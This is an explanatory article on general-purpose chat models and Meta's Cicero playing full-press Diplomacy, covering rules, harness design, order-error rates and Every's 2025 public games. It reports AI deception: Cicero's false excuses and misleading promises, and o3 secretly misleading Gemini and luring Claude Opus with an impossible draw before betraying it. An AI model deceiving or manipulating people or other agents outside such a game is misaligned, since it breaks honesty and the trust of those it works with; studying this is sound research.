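# General-purpose language models playing full-press Diplomacy, 2023 to 2025

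## What is full-press Diplomacy, and why give it to a chat model?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set among the great powers of Europe before the First World War. There are no dice, and players negotiate in private, make promises that the rules don't enforce, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on the game for decades, for most of that time with programs that exchanged coded proposals or did not talk at all. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiated in ordinary English and did well against human players. From 2023, researchers and hobbyists tried the cruder approach of giving the game to large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They used the models as released,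 with no training on Diplomacy and no separate program to choose the moves.

Diplomacy players call their conversations "press". In full-press Diplomacy, players may say anything to each other before each round of moves. In no-press Diplomacy, or "gunboat", they can't send messages and have to guess each other's plans from their moves. Most of the interest in chat models playing Diplomacy concerns the full-press game, because companies build these models for conversation.

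### The rules, and one small battle

Each player controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players draw lots for their powers, which is the only luck in the game under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). On the map, 34 provinces are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it owns. Russia starts with four centres and the other six powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. The first power to own 18 centres wins.

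A year of play has two rounds of movement, spring and autumn, and then a winter in which forces grow or shrink. Players talk before each movement round. In face-to-face games, they have half an hour before the first round and a quarter of an hour before each later one. Each player then writes an order for every unit they control. A unit can hold (stay put), move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. Everybody reveals their orders at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see whether a partner keeps a promise. Units that lose their province retreat or leave the board. A power takes over a centre only if one of its units is there after the autumn round, so a unit that enters a centre in spring and leaves in autumn does not capture it. In winter, powers with more centres than units may build new units at home, and powers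 with fewer must remove some. Players may not talk during retreats or in winter.

The support order makes Diplomacy a game of negotiation. All units have the same strength, and a province can hold only one. On its *AI Diplomacy* page, which sets out the rules for its 2025 games between chat models, the online publication Every explains that each unit counts 1, each valid support adds 1, and the highest total wins. If there is a tie, the units stay where they are.

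Suppose Russia has an army in Prussia, Germany has one next door in Silesia, and an English fleet in the Baltic Sea helps Germany in the battle. In the rulebook's version, the fleet is German.

| What happens | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's army moves on Prussia alone | 1 | 1 | Standoff, nothing moves |
| The English fleet supports the move | 2 | 1 | Germany takes Prussia, the Russian army must retreat |
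| A Russian army in Warsaw supports Prussia in reply | 2 | 2 | Standoff, nothing moves |
| An Austrian army in Galicia also attacks Warsaw | 2 | 1 | Germany takes Prussia |

In the last row, the Austrian attack fails, 1 against 1, but it still cancels the support, because an attack on a supporting unit normally does so whether or not it succeeds.

Germany could bring up the second unit itself, but it starts with only three, its neighbours have at least as many, and any unit it sends to the Russian border is unavailable on the French one. Two powers that agree on a target can usually attack with more units than the target can defend with, while a power acting alone mostly produces standoffs. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives the same reason why players need temporary alliances.

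The number of centres also limits how long an alliance can last. A player needs 18 of the 34 to win, so two allies cannot both win. The official rulebook says, "In order to win the game, a player must eventually stand alone." Once the twelve neutral centres are taken, every gain is another player's loss, and since allies are often neighbours, the last few centres a leader needs are quite likely to be the ally's. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a variant that rewards disarmament, describes the standard game as zero-sum for this reason and notes that players cannot cooperate indefinitely unless they are playing for a draw.

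Players can lie, but one who lies all the time will end up without willing allies, as Renegade Game Studios warns newcomers in its *Quick Start Rules* (2023). Good play mostly means being reliable for several years of game time and breaking an agreement only once or twice, when it matters.

### Lies, broken promises and betrayals

Say England has promised Germany the support in the table, and the German army bounces off Prussia all the same, 1 against 1. Germany cannot tell from the failed attack alone why the help never came. There are at least these possibilities:

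- England never meant to help. The promise was a lie, which here means a statement the sender does not believe or a promise the sender does not intend to keep.
- England meant it at the time, but then Russia made a better offer and England sent the fleet elsewhere. There was no lie. There was a broken promise, meaning a commitment in a message that the sender's next orders do not fulfil, and it was also a betrayal, meaning that the sender chose to break it.
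- England meant it to the end, but wrote the order to support an army moving from Berlin when the army was in Silesia. A support order has to match the move it supports, and the rulebook holds players to their mistakes as long as the order is legal. This is a broken promise and nothing worse.

In the first case, England's lie leads to a broken promise and a betrayal, but a lie need not lead to either. England could falsely tell Germany that Austria is planning to attack Munich, without making any promise. A player can also make a promise in bad faith, then reconsider and keep it.

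Studies of the game often ignore these differences. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any chat model play full games. Their paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, reports a "betrayal rate", which is the share of promises that a model did not keep, whatever the cause. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is more carefully worded. It defines a broken commitment as an action that a player promised in a message but did not include in their final orders. The definition leaves out intention, and the paper accepts that honest mistakes will count. It also notes the complication that "I typed my order wrong" is itself a common lie.

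Researchers asked human players to mark their own messages as true or false during 24 games, and the players marked 318 of 7,395 messages as lies. The automatic check for broken commitments flagged only 98 human messages. Some of the gap comes from flaws in the check, which missed false offers of alliance unless they named a particular move. About half of its flags were also wrong. But some of the gap must come from lies that broke no commitment, because players also marked false reports about third parties and evasive talk about alliances, which no order can confirm or refute. Counting broken promises is therefore a poor way to count lies, even among people, who can at least report what they meant.

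Diplomacy attracts people who study negotiation mainly because they can compare what players say with what they do, which is hard to do in most kinds of conversation. Messages can be about anything, but many concern named units and provinces, and a few minutes later there is a complete record of what the speaker did. The outcome is also objective, since supply centres can be counted on the map and nobody has to rate how persuasive a player was. How to turn centres into a score is less settled, because outright wins are rare and most games end in an agreed draw or at a fixed date. As a side effect, researchers have tended to measure what is easiest. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) includes the complaint that much of the work on language models emphasises how games end and neglects what the players said along the way.

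### Cicero

Cicero is the starting point for the later work, but it was very different from a chat model. Its messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which was small even in 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues took a model trained on general internet text and trained it further on 40,408 human games from the website webDiplomacy, containing almost 13 million messages. On its own, such a model would have written like a typical player on the site, whether or not that helped it win.

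To solve this, the team steered the dialogue with "intents", which are sets of planned orders for the sender and the recipient of a message. A second model, trained on games in which the players appeared to be telling the truth, labeled every message in the training data with the orders the writer seemed to have in mind. The dialogue model then learned to write messages that fit a given pair of plans. When Cicero played, a planning engine supplied the plans.

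The engine had to predict what six other players would do and find a good answer to it. For each player *i* it looked for a policy π_i, a probability for each possible set of orders, that maximised

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is how well the player can expect to do given everyone else's policies, π_−i. The term τ_i is a prediction of what a human in that seat would do after those conversations, and D_KL measures how far the policy strays from it. The larger λ is, the more closely the predicted moves follow usual human behaviour rather than the player's own interests. A promise therefore affected Cicero's forecast without a separate judgement of whether it was sincere. If England had offered support, τ would make that support more likely, and the first term would make it less likely if England stood to gain by cheating. Cicero used a smaller λ to choose its own final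 move than to predict the other players' moves, so it could depart further from human habit.

The engine replanned every time a message went out or came in. A series of filters then rejected any draft message that was nonsense, contradicted the plan, or would give too much away to an enemy.

Between August and October 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the humans, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Games stopped at the end of 1908, and the players split the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held. A player with 10 centres, facing others with 8, 6, 5 and 5, would get 100/250, or 40%. An equal share among seven players is 14.3%. Because the seven shares add up to 100%, Cicero's high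 score lowered the human average, so it is probably fairer to say that Cicero did about 1.8 times as well as an average seat than that it doubled the human score. The result is strong either way, but the games were fast, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

Cicero's developers described it as largely honest, and the design partly supports this, since its messages about the current turn started from the orders it planned to play. But Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero would stop writing to a player it was about to attack. Its drafts were all truthful, so the filter rejected all of them and Cicero sent nothing. If it was still trying to work with that player afterwards, it would often open the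 next round with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". The excuse worked well, at least the first time, and Zijlstra presumes Cicero had learned it from human players, who often make similar excuses after a silence.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the published games and entirely rejected the claim that Cicero was honest. In their best example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then assured England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. That betrayal does not necessarily show that Cicero lied, because it may have changed its plan after making the agreement. They also found that, after a ten-minute server failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

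These examples are hard to explain away, but they may be weaker evidence of planning than Park and colleagues suggest. The engine controlled only what Cicero said about the current turn. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitated humans, so a promise about next year could be whatever a person would have said in that position. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran their check on new games and found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of the humans' messages to each other. The check was often wrong, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Cicero does seem to have deceived people, but it was probably still more dependable than the people it played.

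### A chat model on its own

Without a planning engine, an off-the-shelf model has no separate forecast of the other six players and no trained estimate of a position's value. Its training data will have included text about Diplomacy, but not thousands of human games with the messages linked to the moves. Most importantly, its messages agree with its orders only to the extent that the model itself keeps them consistent, whereas Cicero's engineers built that link into the system.

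Cicero provides some evidence of how much the link mattered. Bakhtin and colleagues had experts judge messages for 126 game situations. When the dialogue model received both the board and a plan, 93% of its messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when it received only the board and 76% when it received neither. The model was small, and the comparison is only limited evidence. The engine also mattered a great deal for the moves themselves, and Wongkamjan and colleagues later credited Cicero's wins far more to its strategy than to its communication.

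Cicero did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over the course of a game, and it could not deliberately explain itself or reveal a secret at a useful moment. A chat model can at least try to do these things, which is a large part of why people wanted to watch chat models play. The organisers at Every wanted to know whether systems designed as faithful assistants would keep their word in a competition or deceive others when it helped them.

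A chat model can also fail to keep its word because it writes an invalid order. When Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models in 2025, the game software rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed every legal move. The models were particularly weak at support orders, the kind allies most often need from each other.

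## How is a chat model made to play a whole game?

A chat model takes in and returns text, so it can't look at a map. It also retains nothing from one request to the next unless the earlier text is sent again. For a model to play a whole game of Diplomacy, a program called a harness has to describe the board in words, pass messages between the seven players, collect their orders, and repeat these steps each season until somebody wins or the game reaches a fixed end date.

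Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets any chat model play full games of Diplomacy. Its description first appeared in August 2025 and was formally published in March 2026, in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The harness builds on an existing game engine, which tracks the units, checks whether orders are legal and works out who wins each battle. The harness handles everything between that engine and the models.

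### Putting the board into words

*How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) describes a first attempt that listed every territory, unit and possible move for the models, in lists that grew longer each turn. Games froze in the middle of a move, and the models gave more or less random orders, many of which broke basic rules. Sam Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether a person could play from the same text, and the answer was obviously no. The team rewrote it as plain summaries of who controlled what and which territories bordered each other, and added things a human player would keep in mind, such as which other players were friendly.

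In the finished version, the harness fills in a template before each request. The template states which power the model is playing, the season, the year in which the game ends, the position of every unit and the owner of every supply centre. It also includes the model's current goals, its opinion of each other player, earlier orders and their results, its latest diary entries and a list of possible orders. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues had already given models much of this kind of information, including past conversations, recent orders and the places each unit could reach. The more unusual part of the 2025 harness is a tactical briefing for each unit, so the model doesn't have to work out distances on a map it cannot see.

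These are selected lines from the briefing for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol. "A" stands for army and "F" for fleet. A dash means "moves to", "S" means "supports" and "H" means "holds".

| Line in the briefing | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Units present: F SEV (RUSSIA)` | A Russian fleet is in Sevastopol |
| `BLA (WATER)` | The Black Sea is next to it |
| `F ANK (TURKEY), path [SEV->ARM->ANK]` | A Turkish fleet is in Ankara, two steps away through Armenia |
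| `BUL (Controlled by None), path [SEV->BLA->BUL]` | Bulgaria is a supply centre that nobody owns, two steps away |
| `F SEV - BLA (unoccupied)` | The fleet could move to the Black Sea, which is empty |
| `Available Support: F ANK S F SEV - BLA` | The Turkish fleet could support that move |
| `F SEV H` | The fleet could stay where it is |

The harness works out these paths separately for armies and fleets, because armies cannot cross water on their own. But each path is a route for the model's own unit, and an enemy may have a shorter one. The briefing lists the Turkish army in Smyrna as three steps from Sevastopol, because a Russian fleet would have to go through the Black Sea and Constantinople to reach it. The Turkish army could go through Armenia and attack Sevastopol on its second move, so a model that used the path to judge danger would overestimate how much time it had.

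The printed examples also contain mistakes. In the Sevastopol briefing, all the units are in their starting positions, when nobody owns the neighbouring supply centre of Rumania. Yet the list of nearest supply centres omits Rumania and gives three that are two steps away. A shorter example for Venice, which Duffy and colleagues kept in the 2026 version, wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre. These may just be slips in preparing the figures, but if the models received the same text, the harness caused some of their weaker moves.

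### Sending messages

Each model also gets standing instructions that set a goal of 18 supply centres and advise it to expand aggressively, give every unit an order and avoid holding. Duffy and colleagues describe their baseline prompts as minimal, and these instructions are milder than the prompts they later wrote to make models attack more. But the baseline instructions still encourage aggression, so a model that attacks its neighbours in these games is partly following instructions.

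A turn begins with negotiation. All seven models write at the same time, and each can send private messages to particular players or a public message to everyone. Under the instructions, a model should prioritize recent messages that need a reply and keep its conversations consistent unless it chooses to ignore someone. In the games Duffy and colleagues used to compare models, players had three such rounds before each set of moves. In its public games, Every limited each player to five messages per negotiation phase. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a league for model-run players that was active in 2026, all seven powers also write at the same time before they move.

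Players have little room to bargain when they all write their messages at the same time. In the earlier example, Germany wants an English fleet in the Baltic Sea to support its attack on Prussia. Germany can ask in the first round and England can agree in the second, which leaves one round to settle details or react to news from a third player. Nobody can answer a last-round message before orders are due. If Germany changes its target in that round, England may learn of the change but can't object. If both propose changes at once, they may end up with two different plans. People playing in the same room can reply to each other as often as they like until time runs out.

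After a round of messages, the model receives what the players wrote, along with the board, a summary of its diary, its goals and its opinions of the other powers. It then writes a summary of its own. This has to cover the main agreements and the model's intentions for the coming orders, including which moves it has agreed to make and whether it intends to make them. The model also updates its goals and rates each other power on a five-point scale:

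| Enemy | Unfriendly | Neutral | Friendly | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The model keeps notes from turn to turn in its private diary. Duffy says the team wanted the models to set out their goals there and reflect on past moves, negotiations and outcomes. The harness also writes an account of each turn's events on the board, which the models can read before deciding what to do next. A chat model has no other memory of the game, so a grudge or a long-term plan will last only if it is in this material or the model can work it out again from the position.

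The question about intentions is useful for studying deception. If England promised support but its summary includes a plan to leave its fleet where it is, the missing support order was deliberate. But the model writes the summary after the messages, so it doesn't prove that England was already lying when it made the promise. The wording may also affect the model's behaviour, because asking a player whether it intends to keep its agreements reminds it that it could break them. A model that might otherwise have carried out the agreed plan automatically now has to decide whether to do so. Researchers could easily test this by removing the question and comparing the orders.

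### Getting from a promise to an order

For the orders, the model receives the filled-in template again with new instructions. It first reasons in ordinary text, then lists its orders in a fixed format that the harness can read. England's order to support the German attack would be `F BAL S A SIL - PRU`, which means the fleet in the Baltic Sea supports the army in Silesia moving to Prussia.

If the model takes more than 30 seconds, returns something the harness can't read or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails too, it substitutes a default. A unit without a usable order holds, and a model that fails during negotiation sends no messages. The game therefore continues after a failure, but the other players can't tell whether a model stayed silent or left a unit in place by choice or because of a technical failure. Once all the orders are in, the engine works out the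 results and the next phase begins.

The model does not see the full record of the negotiation when it writes its orders, which matters a great deal when researchers count broken promises. The instructions for the summary warn about this and say that the model must use the summary to pass on whatever its "future self" will need. The published prompts are not entirely consistent, because the template for the order step has a space for messages from the current round. Perhaps the harness leaves that space empty or includes only some of the messages, since the warning would make little sense if the whole conversation were there.

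So England could agree to support Germany, leave the agreement out of its summary, and then unintentionally break its promise by using the fleet for something else. A vague note could cause the same problem. "Cooperate with Germany in the east" fairly describes the conversation, but it omits which army England agreed to support, where that army is and where it is going, all of which England needs to write the order.

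The list of possible orders leaves out support for other powers' units. Duffy and colleagues describe the prompt as listing all legal moves, but their order instructions say that the list covers a unit's own moves and support for the model's other units. The model has to work out any other order itself by looking at which units are next to its own. For example, the briefing for Sevastopol shows Russia that the Turkish fleet could support a Russian move to the Black Sea, but not how Russia's own fleet could support a Turkish move there.

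This makes it easier for a model to ask for help than to give it. England can copy its own move from the list, but it has to construct the order it promised Germany. That order works only if the fleet could itself move to Prussia, the army is in Silesia, and Germany orders that army to attack. Cicero avoided this problem because it had a planning engine. In the 2025 harness, the model writes its messages and its orders in separate requests, connected mainly by its own notes.

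Support promises are harder to keep than promises to stay out of a province, even for a player that means to keep them. In the betrayal rates that Duffy and colleagues report, a high rate for support promises could therefore reflect strategy, forgetfulness or trouble with the notation, in unknown proportions. When a model writes in its diary that it will betray an ally and then does so, the betrayal is still deliberate.

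### How often the orders fail

The 6–14% of orders that the engine rejected came from games in which the tested model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. A player needs several good orders at once, and one failed order can ruin a joint attack. If errors were independent, a model with ten units and a 6% error rate would complete a turn without an invalid order about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). At a 14% error rate, it would do so only about 22% of the time.

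For most models, the number of invalid orders per turn rose as they gained units. Some increase would be expected even if large armies didn't confuse the model, because a model that gets one order in ten wrong will average 0.3 mistakes with three units and one with ten. But Duffy and colleagues also found that a smaller share of orders succeeded as the prompt grew longer, which happens when there are more units to describe. The longer text, the harder position, or both could be responsible, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

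OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, which reason at length before answering, made hardly any more mistakes as their forces grew, so the share of their orders that were invalid must have fallen. This is a large practical advantage in Diplomacy because losing orders to formatting mistakes is especially harmful when a player is close to winning. That player has the most units to manage and often faces several opponents working together.

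A valid order can still achieve nothing. If England orders its fleet to support a German attack from Silesia, but Germany keeps its army there, the engine accepts England's order, but it has no effect. Such "void" orders are failures of coordination and do not count towards the 6–14%. Duffy and colleagues found that even the stronger models' orders to support a move succeeded only about half the time. Some were void, and others failed because an enemy attacked the supporting unit or drove it out of its province. Support orders were also fairly rare outside large models such as o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Many of the other models, particularly the small ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time.

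### Replaying one moment

Testing a new prompt over whole games is expensive, and a lucky alliance in the first year can change the rest of the game. Duffy and colleagues instead used a method they call Critical State Analysis. They took a position from one phase of a game, changed something such as the prompt, and had the models replay that phase between 30 and 120 times.

This uses about one eightieth as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) as playing the same number of whole games to 1930. That is roughly the expected saving, since a game of that length has 60 movement rounds, plus retreats and winters. The saving allows much larger samples for the same money. For an outcome that happens about half the time, increasing the number of trials from 20 to 120 reduces the standard error from 11 percentage points to under 5.

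To improve the orders, the team had Devstral-Small play all seven powers in one such phase. They chose this model because its many mistakes left plenty of room to improve. Three changes to the prompt clearly helped.

The simplest change was to add a short list of possible moves after the long tactical briefings. This prompt worked better, even though the briefings already contained the same moves. Part of the model's difficulty must therefore have been finding the relevant line in a lot of text. The result also suggests that length alone was not the problem, because the added list made the prompt slightly longer.

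The team also tried explaining how support works and adding twelve examples. More orders succeeded overall, but most of the improvement came from ordinary moves, and the success rate of support orders, the model's particular weakness, barely changed. Ordinary moves may have improved because the model attempted support more often, so that more of its attacks had help even though each support order was as likely to fail as before. Or the examples may have made the notation clearer.

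The third useful change was removing the order history from the prompt for writing orders. Duffy and colleagues did this because they had noticed that orders from earlier rounds influenced what models did next. The success rate improved. Old orders may be bad examples, since an attack that made sense last season can be pointless or impossible once the units have moved.

Earlier programs used order history. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) describes DipNet, a neural network trained to play without messages, which received the previous round's orders along with the current board. If an army in Marseilles had supported another army's move from Paris to Burgundy, the input recorded who owned both armies and who was being attacked. DipNet could learn from such patterns who was allied with whom, and one round of past moves was enough. A chat model has messages and its own ratings for the same purpose,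 so it can probably do without the history when it writes orders. The history would still be useful during negotiation, for instance to check whether a player who promises support gave it last time.

All three changes together worked best. But the test covered one small model in one phase, and it measured whether orders succeeded, not whether they were wise. A prompt that produced only cautious moves could do well by this measure and still lose the game. Duffy and colleagues also kept the simpler baseline prompts for their main comparison between models, because they wanted to see how models behaved with little coaching. The invalid-order rates of 6–14% come from those baseline prompts, and the same models might have done better with the improved ones.

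### What it costs

Each model in the comparison played 20 games, each running to the end of 1925 at the latest. The 20 games cost from $15 for Mistral-Small to $250 for o3, or 75 cents to $12.50 per game. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a complete game between models with 24 billion parameters at about a dollar, and such models can run on a good home computer. A set of 120 replays of a single phase cost less than $10.

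Small models filled the other six seats partly because they were cheap. At these rates, a game with o3 in all seven seats would have cost over $80, and 20 such games over $1,600. Using the same opponents each time and always giving the tested model France also makes the results easier to compare. However, the comparison only shows how models play against six weak opponents, which may be unusually easy to beat or persuade.

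### Letting the model look things up

Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, also tried letting the model request information as it needed it. The company's *Diplomacy RL* is a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B that it trained in December 2025 to play France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast. The model had twelve tools, which it could use to list its units, look up possible orders, read and send messages, write in a diary or consult the rulebook. It had up to 40 turns in each phase before it had to move on.

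A model with tools can reread a conversation before it acts, which would solve the problem of the missing negotiation record if the model does reread it. During training, the average number of turns in a ten-phase game rose from 117 to 221, and the average number of supply centres rose from 3.93 to 4.87. Good Start Labs had no separate test, so these figures show progress in training, not how well the finished model plays. The reward also included a small bonus for each message sent before a move, which encouraged the model to send messages whether or not they helped.

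This model was trained on the game, so its results are weak evidence of what an off-the-shelf model can do. The company also wanted to see what else the training might improve. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Diplomacy training made Qwen3-235B more than 10% better at other games, including Hanabi and Wordle, and that the model also did better on a customer support test.

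## What happened when frontier models played one another in public in 2025?

The harness first reached the public as entertainment on 5 June 2025, when Every launched AI Diplomacy with a live stream on Twitch, a website where people mostly watch others play video games. Seven chat models at a time played on a 3D map of Europe, with music and a synthetic narrator. Several of them were frontier models, meaning the most capable of their day. Almost 50,000 people watched, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), which announced that the project had become a company, Good Start Labs.

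Duffy had started building it that spring, when AI researchers were publicly complaining that the usual tests of language models were no longer very informative. Every's launch essay mentions that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had closed its popular leaderboard, and that a prominent researcher responded to Claude 4 by tweeting that they no longer cared about current benchmarks. Most such tests are fixed lists of questions, and new models were getting nearly all of them right. A game against other models gets harder as the opponents improve. Every says the work of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, inspired the project. In Every's October 2025 interview, *We Taught AI to Play Games*, Duffy recalls sharing early work on Twitter and getting encouraging replies, after which several researchers offered to help.

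The line-up had 18 models, including four from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o), three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and 3.7 Sonnet) and three from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3). DeepSeek and Alibaba had two each, and Meta, Mistral and xAI had one each.

Sources disagree on how many games the models played. Every's newsletter that week (2025) reported "dozens of games" lasting up to 36 hours each. Two press reports on Duffy's launch essay give a smaller number. *Will Gemini try to outsmart his opponents, or will o3 stab Claude*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, reports about 15 games, and Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports 15. Perhaps the larger figure includes trial runs. The difference affects how strong the results are as evidence.

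### Who won

OpenAI's o3 won most of the games. The only other winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won once, according to Firstpost. DeepSeek's R1 came close several times and cost far less to run than o3, about 200 times less according to dev.ua and about 100 times less according to Duffy in the October interview. The Claude models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick won no games. Duffy was nevertheless impressed by how well Llama 4 Maverick recruited allies and planned betrayals, and later named it and o3 among the biggest schemers.

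Duffy thought the two winners played very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at judging its options on the board and choosing moves that left it in a position to overwhelm its neighbours. o3 relied more on the other players. It built coalitions and turned the others against anyone who was becoming too strong.

Both approaches appear in the best-known episode, pieced together here from the newsletter and dev.ua's report. The two accounts seem to describe the same game, although neither is explicit about this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, was close to winning. o3 organised a coalition to stop it and needed Claude Opus 4, until then Gemini's loyal ally, so it offered Opus a four-way draw. Opus changed sides, and Germany's advance failed. o3 then betrayed Opus, eliminated it and won the game.

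While it led the coalition, o3 secretly protected Germany from elimination. There is a fairly ordinary reason to do this, although Every presents it as a dazzling twist. If Germany had collapsed at once, the neighbouring powers would have taken most of its supply centres, and one of them might have become the new leader. A weak Germany kept those centres from them and gave the coalition a reason to stay together until o3 was ready to attack. o3's diary for those turns might show whether it reasoned this way.

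### Did o3 lie?

The organisers' strongest evidence of deception is a diary entry in which o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, again played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was preparing to exploit Germany's collapse. o3 then attacked. The entry makes an honest mistake very unlikely, but o3 wrote it after the deception, so it doesn't establish what o3 intended when it sent the misleading messages. Duffy said in October that some models also wrote down beforehand that they would break a promise of support. That would be better evidence, but Duffy gave no count.

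The newsletter describes o3, playing Italy, telling different players different stories for more than 40 game years, or over 80 rounds of movement, while assuring Germany that they were allies. Only o3's notes carried the plan from one season to the next, so it had to choose each season to continue, and if the notes were clear, it could see what it was doing.

In its offer to Opus, o3 promised a draw, which was impossible in this version of the game. Duffy says the organisers explicitly told the models so. If o3 had understood this, the promise was a lie from the start; otherwise, it may have made the offer in good faith and changed its mind later. Its success at everything else makes a lie from the start more likely, but nobody has published the exchange alongside the diary entries.

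o3 was not alone in this. Duffy's June article on building the harness shows the diaries of o3, as Italy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as France, while each was planning to betray the other.

### Claude and the draw that could not happen

The organisers described Claude Opus 4 as a pacifist. Their announcement on the launch site Product Hunt said that it "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". That is hard to reconcile with their account of the coalition, in which Opus abandoned its ally Gemini in the middle of a war. Opus may have broken no promise, if it told Gemini that the alliance was over or had never promised to stay. But on the facts that Every and the press chose to report, Gemini had at least as much reason to complain about Opus as Opus had to complain about o3.

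It may be more accurate to say that Opus wanted a shared result and would go with whoever offered one. It lost because it believed an offer that the rules made worthless. Duffy attributes its wish for a shared result to principle, saying that Claude stuck to its morals, and Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, said in the same conversation that Claude lost because it was "too honest". But honesty doesn't explain the defeat very well, because a perfectly honest player who remembered the rules would have turned the offer down.

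Opus may instead have misunderstood the rules. Much of what people write about Diplomacy concerns games that can end in a draw, and a model trained on this writing may go on assuming that a draw is possible after one line in a prompt says otherwise. The organisers could have distinguished between the two explanations with little effort by stopping the game just before Opus switched sides and asking it many times how the game could end. Answers that included a draw would show that it had misunderstood the rules. If it answered correctly and still joined the coalition for the sake of a draw, something like a preference for peace would be a better explanation.

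Either way, o3 had found a player it could influence, which is probably the most useful part of the episode for anyone thinking about groups of AI agents. A less scrupulous model can try to win over a model known to favour agreement by offering it agreement. Opus's choice seems to have decided which of two other players won.

### The threat in the Black Sea

DeepSeek's R1 opened one game with the tournament's most widely repeated line, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy wrote that an AI had decided, unprompted, that aggression was the best course of action.

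The threat was "unprompted" in the sense that no one had asked R1 for one. But R1 was playing a game of conquest, and the published version of the harness instructs every model to expand aggressively. The Black Sea is also a conventional subject for Russia and Turkey. Each starts with a fleet next to it, so who may enter it is among the first things they have to discuss. If both fleets move there in the opening round, they bounce and neither is destroyed. Only R1's orders could show whether it had decided on aggression, and none of the accounts includes them.

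The style seems to be R1's own, and Duffy elsewhere describes it as role-play. R1 often used colourful rhetoric, and its manner changed a lot depending on which country it was playing. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England in one game, wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and was eliminated early. The newsletter attributes this to overthinking, based on that game alone.

Spanish technology writers Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, objected to the talk of personalities that followed. They argued that what people see as betrayal is only parameter optimisation, and that the models have no hidden agenda. Their caution is reasonable, but o3 did conceal a plan against Germany, however that plan came about, and wrote it down in a diary that Germany couldn't read. Lacort and Alfaro also attributed each model's style to its maker's culture, saying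 that o3 showed the ruthlessness of Silicon Valley and Claude showed Anthropic's safety principles. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the local culture can't account for much of the difference.

### How far can 15 games rank 18 models?

If o3's messages, diary and orders are as reported, by June 2025 an off-the-shelf model could deliberately deceive another model, sustain the deception and benefit from it, without a planning engine or training on the game. The organisers picked the episode because it was exciting, but a single well-documented game is still enough to show that a model can do something.

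Every called its selection of messages "highlights", which matters a great deal for any claim about how often the models behaved in a given way. A 40-year game has 80 negotiation phases, so seven players sending up to five messages each per phase could produce 2,800 messages. One could probably find an example of nearly any behaviour in that much text. A model that told two memorable lies would look worse in the highlights than one that lied constantly about small things.

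Fifteen games are too few to rank 18 models reliably. They have 105 seats, or just under six per model if shared evenly, so a model could not have played all seven countries. The starting positions are not equal, so a model's results depend partly on which countries it played. If R1 really changed its manner with its country, a handful of games also can't show how much of its behavior came from the model and how much from the country.

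Luck alone could produce much of the table. If every game had a winner and Opus 4 was an average player, with a one-in-seven chance of winning each game, it would still win none of six games about 40% of the time ((6/7)⁶ ≈ 0.40). The three Claude models together would have played about 18 games, and the chance that average players would win none of those is about 6%, which is only suggestive.

The evidence for o3 is better. Every has not published how many games o3 won, but an average player in all 15 games would have less than a one in a thousand chance of winning eight or more. So if o3 won about half the games or more, it was almost certainly stronger than its typical opponent. It is much less clear that it would have been as strong against other opponents. The line-up changed from game to game, and o3's most famous win depended on another model believing its offer of an impossible draw.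 The same offer might have failed against six copies of o3, or six people who play Diplomacy every week. When someone asked on Product Hunt how the models would do against humans, a member of the team replied that they hoped to launch that next.

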